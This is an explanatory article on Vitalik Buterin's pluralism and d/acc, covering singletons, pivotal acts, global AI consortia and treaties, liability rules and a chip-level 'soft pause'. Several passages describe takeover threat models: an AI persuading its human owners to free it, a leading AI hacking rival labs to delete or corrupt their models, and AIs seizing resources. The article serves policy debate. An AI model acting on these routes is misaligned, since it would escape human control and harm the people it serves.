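# Pluralism in d/acc and the case against control by a single AI, company or government

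## What is pluralism in d/acc, and why does Buterin value it?

Vitalik Buterin uses "pluralism" to mean the view that power over the future should stay spread among many independent people, groups and cultures. It is part of d/acc, his wider philosophy of technology. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, which Fortune (2023) ranked as the world's second most valuable blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, with no central operator. He also writes long essays on technology and politics, which have readers well outside the cryptocurrency business.

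Buterin introduced d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), dated 27 November. A month earlier, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto for building technology faster and trusting markets to do it. On 17 November, OpenAI's board had dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. Much of the public argument over the dismissal concerned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all mental work, and whether OpenAI was rushing toward it. Buterin, who joined neither camp, thinks technology has done enormous good and that even a ten-year delay would do great harm. He also thinks that direction matters as much as speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to good directions. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, he pictured the situation as a boy on a road with a bear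 behind him and a fork ahead, where one branch leads to a bright castle and the other to a dark one.

The name d/acc plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin's "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies rather than all of them, and "defensive" means favoring those that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others. "Decentralized" and "democratic" mean that ordinary people and small groups should hold the technology, rather than a central authority.

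In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explained why he wants to combine decentralization, defense and growth by describing what happens when one is missing. If people spread power but ignore defense, attackers have the advantage, and eventually there is a catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power. If they build defenses but let a central authority run them, that authority may become the danger. If they try to stand still, they lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

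Buterin wants to avoid what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can fend off any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Buterin worries about three candidates for that position: an AI that no longer answers to people, a company that owns the strongest AI, and a government that rules through an AI.

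Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers more than tyranny. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a friendly machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed out of sight. A singleton could even contain a great variety of people pursuing separate goals, so pluralism in Buterin's sense requires both cultural variety and someone outside the top agency who can resist it. Bostrom thinks an eventual singleton is more likely than not, and that it could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. But he also warns that a bad singleton would face none of the pressures on a badly run state in a divided world, which loses ground to its rivals, loses people to emigration, and has neighbors who show that life could be different.

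### The limits on rulers

Rulers have always needed many people to carry orders over long distances and watch the population. Buterin argues that modern transport made distance less of a limit in the twentieth century, and that this partly led to the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. AI could now remove the limit of human attention. Governments can already collect more information than their officials could ever read, and AI can read all of it. Buterin describes how surveillance lets authoritarian governments allow a protest to go ahead, then identify the people who attended and quietly go after them later. He points out that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees in late 2023, and he fears that the same kind of technology would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, rule a whole country.

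Dictators are also limited by their reliance on human soldiers, who can refuse orders. Buterin writes that if robots replaced soldiers, a dictator could get drunk at 10 pm, take offense at something on Twitter at 11 pm, and have an invasion fleet across the border before midnight.

In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute admits that he had largely missed this point about war. Wars that last months or years have always needed some political legitimacy, even under dictators. The surveillance argument puzzled him, because Apple, Google and Microsoft know far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about East Germans, yet they don't behave like the Stasi. The usual explanations are that companies have no prisons and that customers can leave. He finds both weak, especially the second, since leaving is so hard in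 practice.

Nielsen's puzzle is a fair warning against assuming that what could happen will happen. The OpenAI comparison also makes tyranny look easier than it would be, because customers want the service, while subjects may fight back. Buterin can concede some of this, because his argument requires only that control is getting easier, so that everyone else's safety depends more and more on the character of whoever holds it.

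### Rule by the well-meaning

Buterin complained in 2023 that far too many plans to save the world give "extreme and opaque power" to a small group judged trustworthy and hope they use it wisely. He was thinking of proposals for a single international AI project, and of the "pivotal act", one AI-assisted action that permanently removes the danger of others building an unsafe AI. When power is opaque, outsiders cannot see mistakes and so cannot correct them.

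Buterin's main example of a central authority failing is Covid. In *d/acc* he points out that major governments funded gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in order to study them, and that this work may have started the pandemic, though that is unproven. He adds that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. This second example is better supported, and it suits his argument better because it involves an authority being wrong while others deferred to it, without malice or an accident. He wants technology that protects people without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

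Buterin is also wary of people who sincerely believe their own culture is best. In *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025), an essay about founding new communities, he argues that people convince themselves of this too easily and then treat the conviction as a license to dominate others. He does allow exceptions, including the campaign against smoking and the American federal government's push against segregation in the 1960s. The segregation case is awkward for a pluralist because central power was the remedy for oppression by local authorities. Buterin's view therefore has to be a strong presumption against central power rather than a rule.

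Buterin also considers the case where the ruler really is good and is a machine. He looked for a depiction of a future with superintelligent AI that he would want to live in, and came to the Culture, the rich spacefaring society of Iain Banks's novels. Humans there live in comfort under the care of vastly intelligent machines called Minds. On a closer look, he found that the Minds make the decisions and the humans, even the apparent heroes, carry out errands for them. He quotes "Against the Culture", an essay in which the critic Gavin Leech complains that the Minds don't need the humans, while the humans "need to be needed". Leech adds that perhaps only a few people feel that need strongly enough to give up the comforts.

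Buterin also expects competition to push the world this way, because a civilization that lets machines decide will outperform one that insists on human control. The machines also might not wait to be given control. He compares their position to that of an adult who is the legal slave of an eight-year-old child and who, given enough time to talk, could probably persuade the child to sign a paper setting the adult free. He therefore thinks humans could easily end up as pets and would find it very hard to reverse.

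Nielsen replies that humans still hold the world chess championship, even though the game is fiercely competitive and computers play far better than any human. This comparison seems too hopeful, because chess stays human only as long as organizers keep machines out and audiences prefer it that way, and no organizer can keep machines out of war or price competition. His other reply is harder to dismiss. He argues that people have already lost some of the agency Buterin wants to protect, because they live under forces larger than any person, such as big organizations and markets.

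The complaint about the Culture is a value judgment, and readers who would happily live there won't share it. For those who do, better alignment (making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend or value) would not resolve it, because the Minds are already kind. Adding more Minds would not resolve it either, since Banks's society already has a great many and its humans are no freer as a result.

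### Defense and freedom

Buterin thinks power can stay dispersed when attacking is hard, even though some people will always want to concentrate it. His standard example is Switzerland, which is about as close as the real world comes to a classical-liberal utopia. As Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, summarizes the argument, mountains made it difficult for the small Swiss polities to attack one another or for outsiders to attack them, so political power stayed local. Island states had a similar advantage because they were easy to trade with but hard to invade, a combination Buterin thinks is close to ideal for human flourishing. Where defense is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

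A few favorable cases do not establish a general rule. Castles were excellent defensive technology, but they protected the lord, so it also matters who owns the defenses. Buterin made this distinction himself when he restated d/acc in 2025, saying he wanted defense as in Switzerland or Zomia, the Southeast Asian highlands where peoples long lived outside the reach of states, and not as in medieval feudalism.

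Buterin also argues from his own experience. Gitcoin, a program that funds public goods around Ethereum, uses a formula that rewards projects with many separate supporters. Some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom part of the community considered harmful. Buterin proposed letting people pay a dollar to reduce a project's funding, and lots of people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups are fairly good at rewarding and bad at punishing, which is why even democratic organizations often leave punishment to a board. Freedom avoids some of the need for punishment because people are expected to tolerate one another. Defensive tools can reduce that need further, since an air filter protects its owner without any vote on who is to blame.

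Buterin sorts defensive technology into four kinds, and his essays offer examples of each:

- **Large-scale physical defense:** solar panels and batteries, which make a place less dependent on distant supplies.
- **Biological defense:** filtered indoor air, which slows an infection before anyone has identified it.
- **Cyber defense:** zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a fact (that one holds a valid identity document, say) without revealing the data behind it.
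- **Information defense:** Community Notes on Twitter, now X, where a correction appears under a post once people who usually disagree have rated it helpful.

Buterin illustrates biological defense with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60 percent of people mask when they hear the beep and stay home if they test positive. Because air filters are already slowing the spread, this is enough to make the disease die out within two months. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the mechanism he cares about, in which many people act on good information without a lockdown.

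Nielsen doubts that anyone can sort technologies this way, because most of them are dual use. Nuclear powers have described their weapons as defensive. A technology isn't necessarily offensive because one group can use it to kill another, since a group can also kill by withholding a vaccine, and nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. He thinks it is often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though people deceive themselves about that too. Buterin concedes that the categories will be imperfect. His 2025 wording is easier to defend, because a tool only has to work better for building and protecting than for destroying. Indoor air filters meet that standard easily, but programs that find software flaws don't, because they help both the people who fix the flaws and the people who exploit them. Much of AI looks more like these programs than like air filters.

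Nielsen also asks who will pay for safety. It benefits everyone, so sellers cannot charge for most of the benefit, and markets supply too little safety. He notes that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. The 2023 essay does not explain how to change this.

### Cooperation across difference

Decentralization describes how power is distributed, so a thousand armed villages that hate each other are decentralized. Pluralism adds an idea of how the villages should get along. Buterin worked out much of this idea in August 2024 in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, a review of the book *Plurality* by Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang. Weyl is an economist who leads a research project at Microsoft, and Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister, according to New America's *How Technology Can Reinvigorate Democracy*. Weyl defines pluralism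 as a social philosophy that "fosters the flourishing of and cooperation between a diversity of sociocultural groups/systems".

The words "and cooperation between" distinguish this view from libertarianism. Buterin illustrates the difference with lab-grown meat, which Florida had just banned. Balaji Srinivasan, who wrote *The Network State*, would ask how to give people who want lab-grown meat one city and traditionalists another. Weyl and Tang would ask how one society can guarantee both groups their choice while they keep cooperating in everything else. The view also differs from technocracy, in which a small elite and its AI systems distribute the benefits and nobody else has much say. It applies to individuals too, since someone may work with one group, worship with another and argue politics with a third, without belonging entirely to any of them.

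Much of the book is about mechanisms, and one of them, a voting rule, illustrates what it means by "harnessing" difference. When 10,000 people vote independently, most of their votes cancel out, and their net effect is typically about 100 votes, the square root of 10,000. But a bloc of 10,000 that always votes together shifts the result by all 10,000. Weyl and Tang would therefore count N votes that move together as only √N.

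It is hard to know which votes are correlated, and voters have an incentive to hide it. Buterin's solution gives one vote to each *pair* of voters and splits it among the issues on which the two agree. In his example, Alice, Bob and Charlie agree on almost everything and vote "yes" on issue C. David and Eve agree on nothing except C, where both vote "no". "Yes" would win a headcount 3 to 2. Under the pairwise rule, David and Eve put their whole vote on C, while the other three pairs split theirs across so many issues that they put a combined 11/12 of a vote there, so "no" wins. The rule gives more weight to agreement between people who rarely agree, which is also the principle behind Community Notes. Buterin does not claim that the scheme solves the problem completely. In the version used for funding, the money a cheat can extract still grows with the square of the number of accounts he controls.

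*Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* is a friendly review, with reservations, of Weyl and Tang's book. Buterin suspects that the book groups unrelated claims that share a mood, so a reader could accept its voting mathematics and reject its enthusiasm for collaboration. He also finds its hopes too modest. Weyl and Tang speak of raising economic output by 10 percent and extending life by two decades, while he wants a future 10,000 times better than the present. He notes, too, that they write little about some ideas being better than others.

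Buterin later wrote in *Let a thousand societies bloom*, "At heart, I am a pluralist." He explained that when people disagree about how to do things, he leans toward letting both versions exist somewhere and letting people choose. His pluralism relies more on the freedom to leave than Weyl and Tang's does. Buterin thinks that some cultures serve their members much better than others and that all of them could improve, so his view is not relativism. He wants cultures to compete, but not through violence or the ability to go viral. He thinks a person with a radical idea should build a small version, persuade people to come, and find out early whether the idea is crazy. He fears the alternative he sees on Silicon Valley's political right, where people have stopped trying to work around the government and started trying to take it over. Companies and the state then stop checking each other, and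 an idea from a podcast can become national policy without being tested first.

In 2023 Buterin tried this kind of pluralism on a small scale, bringing about 200 people to Montenegro to live for two months in a temporary town called Zuzalu. He considers it a success, but many of its successors became shorter, blander and more like ordinary conferences. He found Próspera, a self-governing zone in Honduras with about 100 residents, too small; where he stayed, there was one restaurant and nothing else within walking distance. He does not expect most people ever to live in such places, but he hopes for a world with somewhat more options.

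Experimenting in a small zone works because the failures stay within it. Buterin calls zones the opposite of scale, and lists "recklessly building superintelligent AI" among the things that make business and politics frightening at scale. People can leave a zone with bad laws, but they cannot move away from a superintelligence that goes wrong, so zones, his favorite way of settling a disagreement, are of little use for deciding whether one should be built, or by whom.

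## How does pluralism answer pivotal acts and global control of AI?

Many people who fear superintelligence think that someone must decide for the whole world whether anyone may build it. Buterin wrote in 2023 that their plans lead, by default, to a minimal world government run through AI. He opposes such a government, but he has since proposed his own form of global control, a switch that could shut down most of the world's AI computing for a year or two.

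### The case for central control

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that voluntary restraint won't be enough. GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better ways to use them. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. It doesn't help if a careful developer builds something weak and safe, because a careless one will build the dangerous version six months later. An agreement among the leaders would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. On this view, adding more independent developers makes matters worse, because everyone's life then depends on the most reckless of them.

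Yudkowsky thinks the first developers to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every kind of mental work) must use it for a pivotal act while they are still few. His usual example is using microscopic machines to burn all the world's GPUs. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it to show roughly how much power the real act would take. He also thinks there is no mild version, because an AI that merely improved public debate would not stop a rival laboratory, and any AI that could stop one would itself be dangerous. The plan therefore depends on someone aligning a very powerful system on the first serious attempt, and he thinks nobody is on course to do that.

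Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that governments act before anyone trains the dangerous system. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban other training runs above a fixed amount of computing, and cloud companies would enforce the ban. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue as before.

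The MAGIC proposal gives two reasons why inspecting many separate developers would not be enough. An AI might improve so fast during training that an audit of the finished system would come too late. Safer designs also give up some capability, so a competitive market favors less safe ones. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also calls for MAGIC, adds that a single project could do its research without a race and under democratic oversight.

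MAGIC would first try to build provably safe systems about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and only then slowly build more capable ones. Its scientists would work in separate compartments on a network cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. Hausenloy and his co-authors admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they would accept a small network of coordinated laboratories. They also recognize that openness to all nations conflicts with secrecy, so they propose that many countries join the ban but few people see the research. They leave aside whether governments would agree to any of this.

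A more recent proposal would ban building superintelligence for now, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The United States and China would lead the treaty through an executive council. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go as far as disrupting a project directly.

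The treaty would also restrict research, though Scher and colleagues call doing so "normally a bad idea". They estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability by two-thirds every year. If that continued, home computers would eventually be enough for dangerous AI, and inspectors would have to monitor them too. They think a halt must cover every country, because the United States would gain only about six months by stopping alone.

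They also reject defensive technology as an alternative, which directly challenges d/acc. Some AI-assisted weapons, perhaps biological ones, may be cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defense eventually wins, there may be a period when attackers can use AI to break into critical systems that nobody has secured yet. Nielsen raised a similar worry in 2023 about "recipes for ruin", his term for civilization-threatening technologies that are trivial to make once someone knows how. He finds d/acc very sensible if none exist, but if they do, he thinks the only workable policy is not to discover them, and d/acc doesn't explain how to manage that.

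### A minimal world government

Buterin's first objection is that a successful MAGIC would naturally become a minimal world government. This is easy to believe because, according to the consortium's own plan, controllable general AI could eventually take over a large share of the economic work people do now. An institution that owned such systems and could shut down any rival on Earth would come close to Bostrom's singleton. Sharing the profits equally among member states would not change who makes the decisions.

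A pivotal act, such as destroying every GPU, would require everyone else to trust whoever did it to stop there. Unlike global control, it is meant to happen once and leave humans in charge of a safer world, but anyone with an AI capable of it could use that AI for many other things. A private team that tried it would probably face arrest, and the government that arrested them would then have the AI.

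His second objection is that people don't trust any particular institution with this much power. *My techno-optimism* reports polls he ran in November 2023, which asked people to imagine a technology too dangerous to leave open to everyone and to choose between a monopoly and a ten-year delay. For AI, this meant that either one group would have it a decade before everyone else, or everyone would wait a decade. He ran the poll on three platforms for each of three possible monopolists: a company, a government and a multinational body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one.

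Buterin admits that each poll was small but thinks the uniform results make up for it. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 351* (2023), called the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal". Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that might become the monopolist. Nielsen is less impressed, because Buterin's Twitter followers tend to want alternatives to state-run money and are therefore likely to dislike central control. Asking on two more platforms does little to fix this bias if the same sort of people follow him there. Under the voting rules that Buterin admires, nine correlated results would count for much less than nine independent ones.

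Even a representative sample would not have settled the matter, because the question was based on the premise that someone had to restrict the technology. Nobody could vote for a world with many developers and no limits. Choosing delay over monopoly therefore does not show a preference for pluralism in AI development. A ten-year delay for everyone also requires someone to find developers who continue and stop them. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is much closer to what the majority chose than a free market in AI would be.

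Buterin partly recognized this in 2023, when he wondered whether people might prefer an outright ban on the most advanced AI research, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, and a rule requiring any permitted models to be open source. He also concluded from his polls that many people now underrate the benefits of technology. If he is right, the respondents were partly mistaken, and the polls are better evidence of what people would accept than of what would be wise.

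Acceptance still matters, because a world authority needs governments that distrust one another to cooperate. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Buterin fears the same outcome. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he objects to plans for a trusted few to race ahead, and sums up the reasoning behind them as "Powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys". His disagreement with the treaty's supporters is therefore narrower than his disagreement with MAGIC, and is mostly about how much power a halt requires.

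### Liability

People who work on AI safety made what Buterin considered the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay. They argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, good defenses will take too long to build, so governments must also slow the dangerous work. In *d/acc*, Buterin conceded that he had offered no specific way to do this and asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the time short.

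He was wary of rules that fit only the technology of the time. SB-1047, a 2024 California bill, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

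He therefore starts with legal liability, the rule that people can sue whoever harms them. He would put it first on users, since they decide what an AI does. User liability would push companies toward what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", tools that respond to a person at every step, and away from AIs that act on their own. It would also give companies less reason to keep their models closed or to spy on customers.

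Some of the users who would be liable for an AI disaster are anonymous or too poor to pay for it. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is neither, so companies would still have to offer products that don't expose customers to ruinous lawsuits. But he accepts that someone with money has to be liable, so he would also include deployers, who run an AI as a service, and developers, who build it. He suggests making owners of hacked equipment liable too. If an AI took over a company's servers to cause a catastrophe, the company would be liable for its poor security, which would give every business a reason to improve its defenses.

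Liability suits a pluralist because it needs no central planner to decide which AI is safe, but it works badly for the largest dangers. Buterin admits that it does not reach militaries and others above the law. Courts also act only after the harm, and no court could collect damages for human extinction. Hausenloy et al. similarly object that audits after training come too late.

### The soft pause

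If he became convinced that liability was too weak, Buterin would add what he calls a soft pause. It would work roughly like this:

1. Manufacturers would build a small security chip into all new industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies would publish cryptographic signatures, and the hardware would run only if it received all three. At least one body would have no military ties.
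3. If a near-superintelligent AI began doing things that risked catastrophe, the signatures would stop, and the computing power available worldwide would fall by 90 to 99 percent.
4. The pause would last one or two years, and the signatures would then resume.

Buterin thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. He aims for less than a complete shutdown because shutting down the last few percent would require kill switches in laptops and harsh measures against small countries. He expects that people would resist any attempt to extend the scheme to home computers because having to go online every week would be annoying.

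Buterin would stop the signers from favoring a country, a company or an army by not naming any device in the signatures, so a signature that worked on one chip would work on all of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a different design, in which each chip gets a fixed budget of computation and its owner must apply for more. That could stop a large training run while leaving smaller work alone, but whoever approves the applications could refuse some owners and favor others. Buterin gives up the ability to stop only large runs so that the signers cannot choose whose chips keep working. He contrasts his approach with the analyst Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States win the AI race and then force limits on China.

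Buterin has continued to support a pause button for AI emergencies. After Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on AI data centers in December 2025, he replied that such a button would be better than slowing AI now, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (2025). EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists international oversight and cryptographic checks among the safeguards Buterin recommended in his latest essay.

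### Who would control the switch?

The signers could only halt hardware, which is much less power than MAGIC would have. They would not own a superintelligence or decide how one is used. Their one decision would be public, and it would stop their own countries' hardware along with everyone else's. This answers much of Buterin's complaint about small groups with extreme and opaque power.

Pluralism doesn't fully answer the case for pivotal acts and global control of AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely. Under Buterin's proposal, AI hardware would need weekly signatures from three bodies, so any one of them could shut it down remotely, even if the other two disagreed. As hospitals and banks came to depend on AI, a body could demand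 a great deal in return for its signature. Requiring only two of the three signatures would remove that leverage, but two careless bodies could then keep the machines running over the third's objection. Buterin's polls don't resolve this problem because they were about a monopoly on AI, not a shared power to stop it.

If all three signers colluded to keep signing through an emergency, the world would be no worse off than without the switch. It would be more worrying if they stopped publishing signatures and passed them privately to one friendly government, whose chips would run while everyone else's stopped. Buterin mentions, as an optional extra, that chips could require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. That would block the private deal, because anyone could then copy the signatures. The all-or-nothing promise depends on this check, so the check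 should be compulsory.

The scheme would also fail if a state made its own chips without the lock, because a pause would then stop everyone else and give that state the lead. In 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced chips, and this concentration makes a worldwide hardware rule conceivable. Ansari warns that it may not last, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, though experts disagree about how close China is to catching up. A government with a chip factory in its territory could also order unlocked chips for its army, and Buterin thinks armies are the main danger. He suggests random inspections. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that countries would not trust one another to enforce an agreement on themselves, so outside inspectors would need access, and someone would have to punish a country that refused. The soft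 pause would therefore need much of the same enforcement as a treaty.

Coinlive reports that one critic called the plan naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it was a "daunting task" but said nearly all proposals for dealing with strong AI are difficult.

Timing may be a worse problem than politics. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as needing research and development, and schemes that require several parties' signatures as speculative, with no prototype. Nobody has worked out what should happen when a signer fails to respond. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop controls of this general kind, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's hardware. Buterin published his idea for the switch in January 2025, and designed it for a world in which superintelligence might be five years away. If work had begun then, the switch would, by that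 estimate, have been ready between mid-2030 and early 2033.

A pause also becomes less effective over time. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, they become nine times as efficient in two years. After a 90 percent cut in the world's computing power, the remaining tenth could do about nine-tenths of what all of it did before. This overstates the problem, because researchers with fewer chips would make slower progress, and a 99 percent cut would remain far more effective. Still, algorithmic progress helps explain why the treaty restricts research as well as hardware, a power that Buterin does not ask for.

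ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) reports that he also wants computing power to be more decentralized. That would make a monopoly on AI less likely, but a pause would cover less computing power if it moved from large data centers to small machines without the lock.

Buterin accepts that liability and the pause both have gaps and are only temporary. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. He would use the extra time to strengthen defenses against the ways an AI might take over, such as hacking computers, releasing a plague or turning people against one another.

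## Can power stay spread among many actors once AI surpasses humans?

Buterin is unsure whether power can stay spread among many actors. The usual alternative to a single global AI project is what he calls polytheistic AI, in which many people and companies build many AIs so that none grows far stronger than the rest. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he pictured an AI for every country, and perhaps for every company and person. He said that, under any political theory based on human history, this would be better than building one central machine and hoping it goes well. But in *My techno-optimism*, he called polytheistic AI "an inherently unstable equilibrium".

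Buterin's doubt that power will stay spread comes partly from Ethereum, whose community tries to stop any one program from controlling more than half of the network. The share of the most popular program, Prysm, fell from over 70 percent to under 45 percent. Buterin counts this as a partial success, but it happened because people noticed the imbalance and pressed one another to fix it, not because the market corrected it automatically. Many other markets have turned out to be natural monopolies, where one firm tends to outgrow the rest. He fears that once AIs are more powerful than humans, nobody will be able to restore the balance among them.

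### How a small lead grows

Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next, adds to the danger that one actor will pull ahead. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that much depends on how fast AIs grow. If they all grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same, but if they grow faster than exponentially, a small lead widens. The worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100, because whoever made the discovery could use it to find all the other improvements first.

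The numbers below are invented to illustrate his argument. Two AIs start with abilities of 1 and 0.8. The faster-than-exponential case follows the equation dx/dt = x², where x is an AI's ability, so an AI with twice the ability improves four times as fast.

| Case | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Equal exponential growth, at any time | grows | grows | 1.25 |
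| dx/dt = x², at t = 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| dx/dt = x², at t = 0.9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| Hundredfold jump by the leader | 100 | 0.8 | 125 |

Under dx/dt = x², the follower always reaches each of the leader's levels a quarter of a time unit later. As growth speeds up, that same delay means a larger gap in ability. As t approaches 1, the leader's ability goes to infinity while the follower's approaches 4, though real AIs would run short of chips or electricity first. If improvement instead gets harder, so that dx/dt = √x, the head start hardly matters by t = 10, when the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's has shrunk to about 1.04.

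### Reasons to expect a balance

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) thinks AI probably gets harder to improve as it advances. Developers must double the resources they put into training for each further equal reduction in a model's error. Algorithms seem to improve by a steady percentage each year, but the field has been growing rapidly, so each unit of effort may be producing less progress. Extra chips and power also take months or years to arrive, no matter how capable the AI is.

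Millidge argues that a leader can escape its rivals only if its ability doubles in much less time than they need to catch up. A three-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if ability doubles every six months, but about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week.

In his early work, Yudkowsky assumed doubling times of seconds to hours because he thought an AI could think at the speed of a computer processor. Millidge replies that today's AIs produce at most a few thousand tokens (word fragments) per second, and that training a successor takes three to six months. A leader in a close race would therefore get few rounds of improvement before the others caught up. But an AI that learned on the job, as people do, could improve without waiting for a new training run. Millidge leans only "weakly away" from very strong self-improvement, and he warns against assuming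 that future AI research will look like today's.

AI progress has also sped up. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) noted that the length of the tasks AIs could finish on their own was doubling roughly every seven months. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Task length is a crude measure of power, but at the earlier rate a three-month lead meant a developer's AIs could finish tasks 1.3 times as long as a rival's, and at the newer rate it means 1.8 times as long. This is still far from a runaway lead, though it is moving in the direction Buterin feared.

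A leading AI would also have to turn its intelligence into control before anyone caught up. Millidge thinks winning elections or buying up the world's computing power would take too long. The quickest way would be to hack rival laboratories and delete their models or quietly corrupt their training. He thinks defenders generally have the advantage in cybersecurity, but suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at attack. The weaker AIs might also ally against the leader, as states have against aspiring empires, which is part of why Millidge considers a world of several AIs more likely.

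A world with many AIs of similar strength would have a safety advantage, because people could learn from the first flawed AI and build the next one better. Millidge points out that the alignment researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 if they had never seen it or its predecessors. The well-behaved AIs could also contain a rogue one, much as societies contain criminals.

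A balance of power among AIs need not include people. Millidge worries that competition would favor AIs that copy themselves or seize resources over AIs that spend some of their effort helping humans. Even well-aligned AIs might drift out of alignment as they learned from one another. Power could then stay spread among machines for centuries while humans had none, which would fit the idea of polytheistic AI but defeat the purpose of Buterin's pluralism.

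### Forcing technology to spread

In his December 2025 essay "Balance of Power", Buterin proposed forcing technology to spread so that leaders cannot get too far ahead. One of his methods is adversarial interoperability, which means making a product that works with a company's product without the company's permission. For example, an independent app could let people use a social network without the network's own software.

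This works best against companies whose strength comes from having all the users. It would do much less against a laboratory that kept its strongest AI for internal use, because outsiders would have no access to the system. A government could order the laboratory to share its methods only if the government were still the more powerful of the two, and it might prefer to keep the methods for itself.

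Accelerationists are more inclined to trust competition. Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc and the computing company Extropic, in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast episode from Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z. They discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, and how open source affects who benefits from it. Speed alone would not keep power spread, because acceleration helps the followers only if it also shortens the time they need to catch up. If everyone's AI doubled in ability every month instead of every six months, a three-month lead would make the leader's AI eight times as capable as a follower's, instead of 1.4 times.

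### Merging with the machines

Buterin's other proposal is for humans to become superintelligent themselves. He would begin with ordinary tools that keep a person involved, such as image editors in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft. He told 80,000 Hours that he often needed 20 rounds of back and forth to get a specific picture from an image generator. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, cutting each exchange from seconds to milliseconds. Later, people might improve their brains biologically or upload their minds to computers.

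He admits that the later stages of merging with AI get weird, would be hard to reverse, and might reach the powerful first. Since the devices would read from and write to people's minds, he wants an open-source movement to lead the work rather than a few corporations. He also thinks superintelligent AIs separate from humans would make these problems worse. Merging would address his fear that humans will end up as pets, while having many AIs would not.

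Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Vitalik Buterin for 80,000 Hours, called his plan to link human brains with AI a false hope. Wiblin argued that dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years, well before good brain interfaces. He also expects a human brain to slow an AI down, just as a bird would slow down a flying machine built around it. The competitive pressure that makes people adopt AI would then make them drop the human part.

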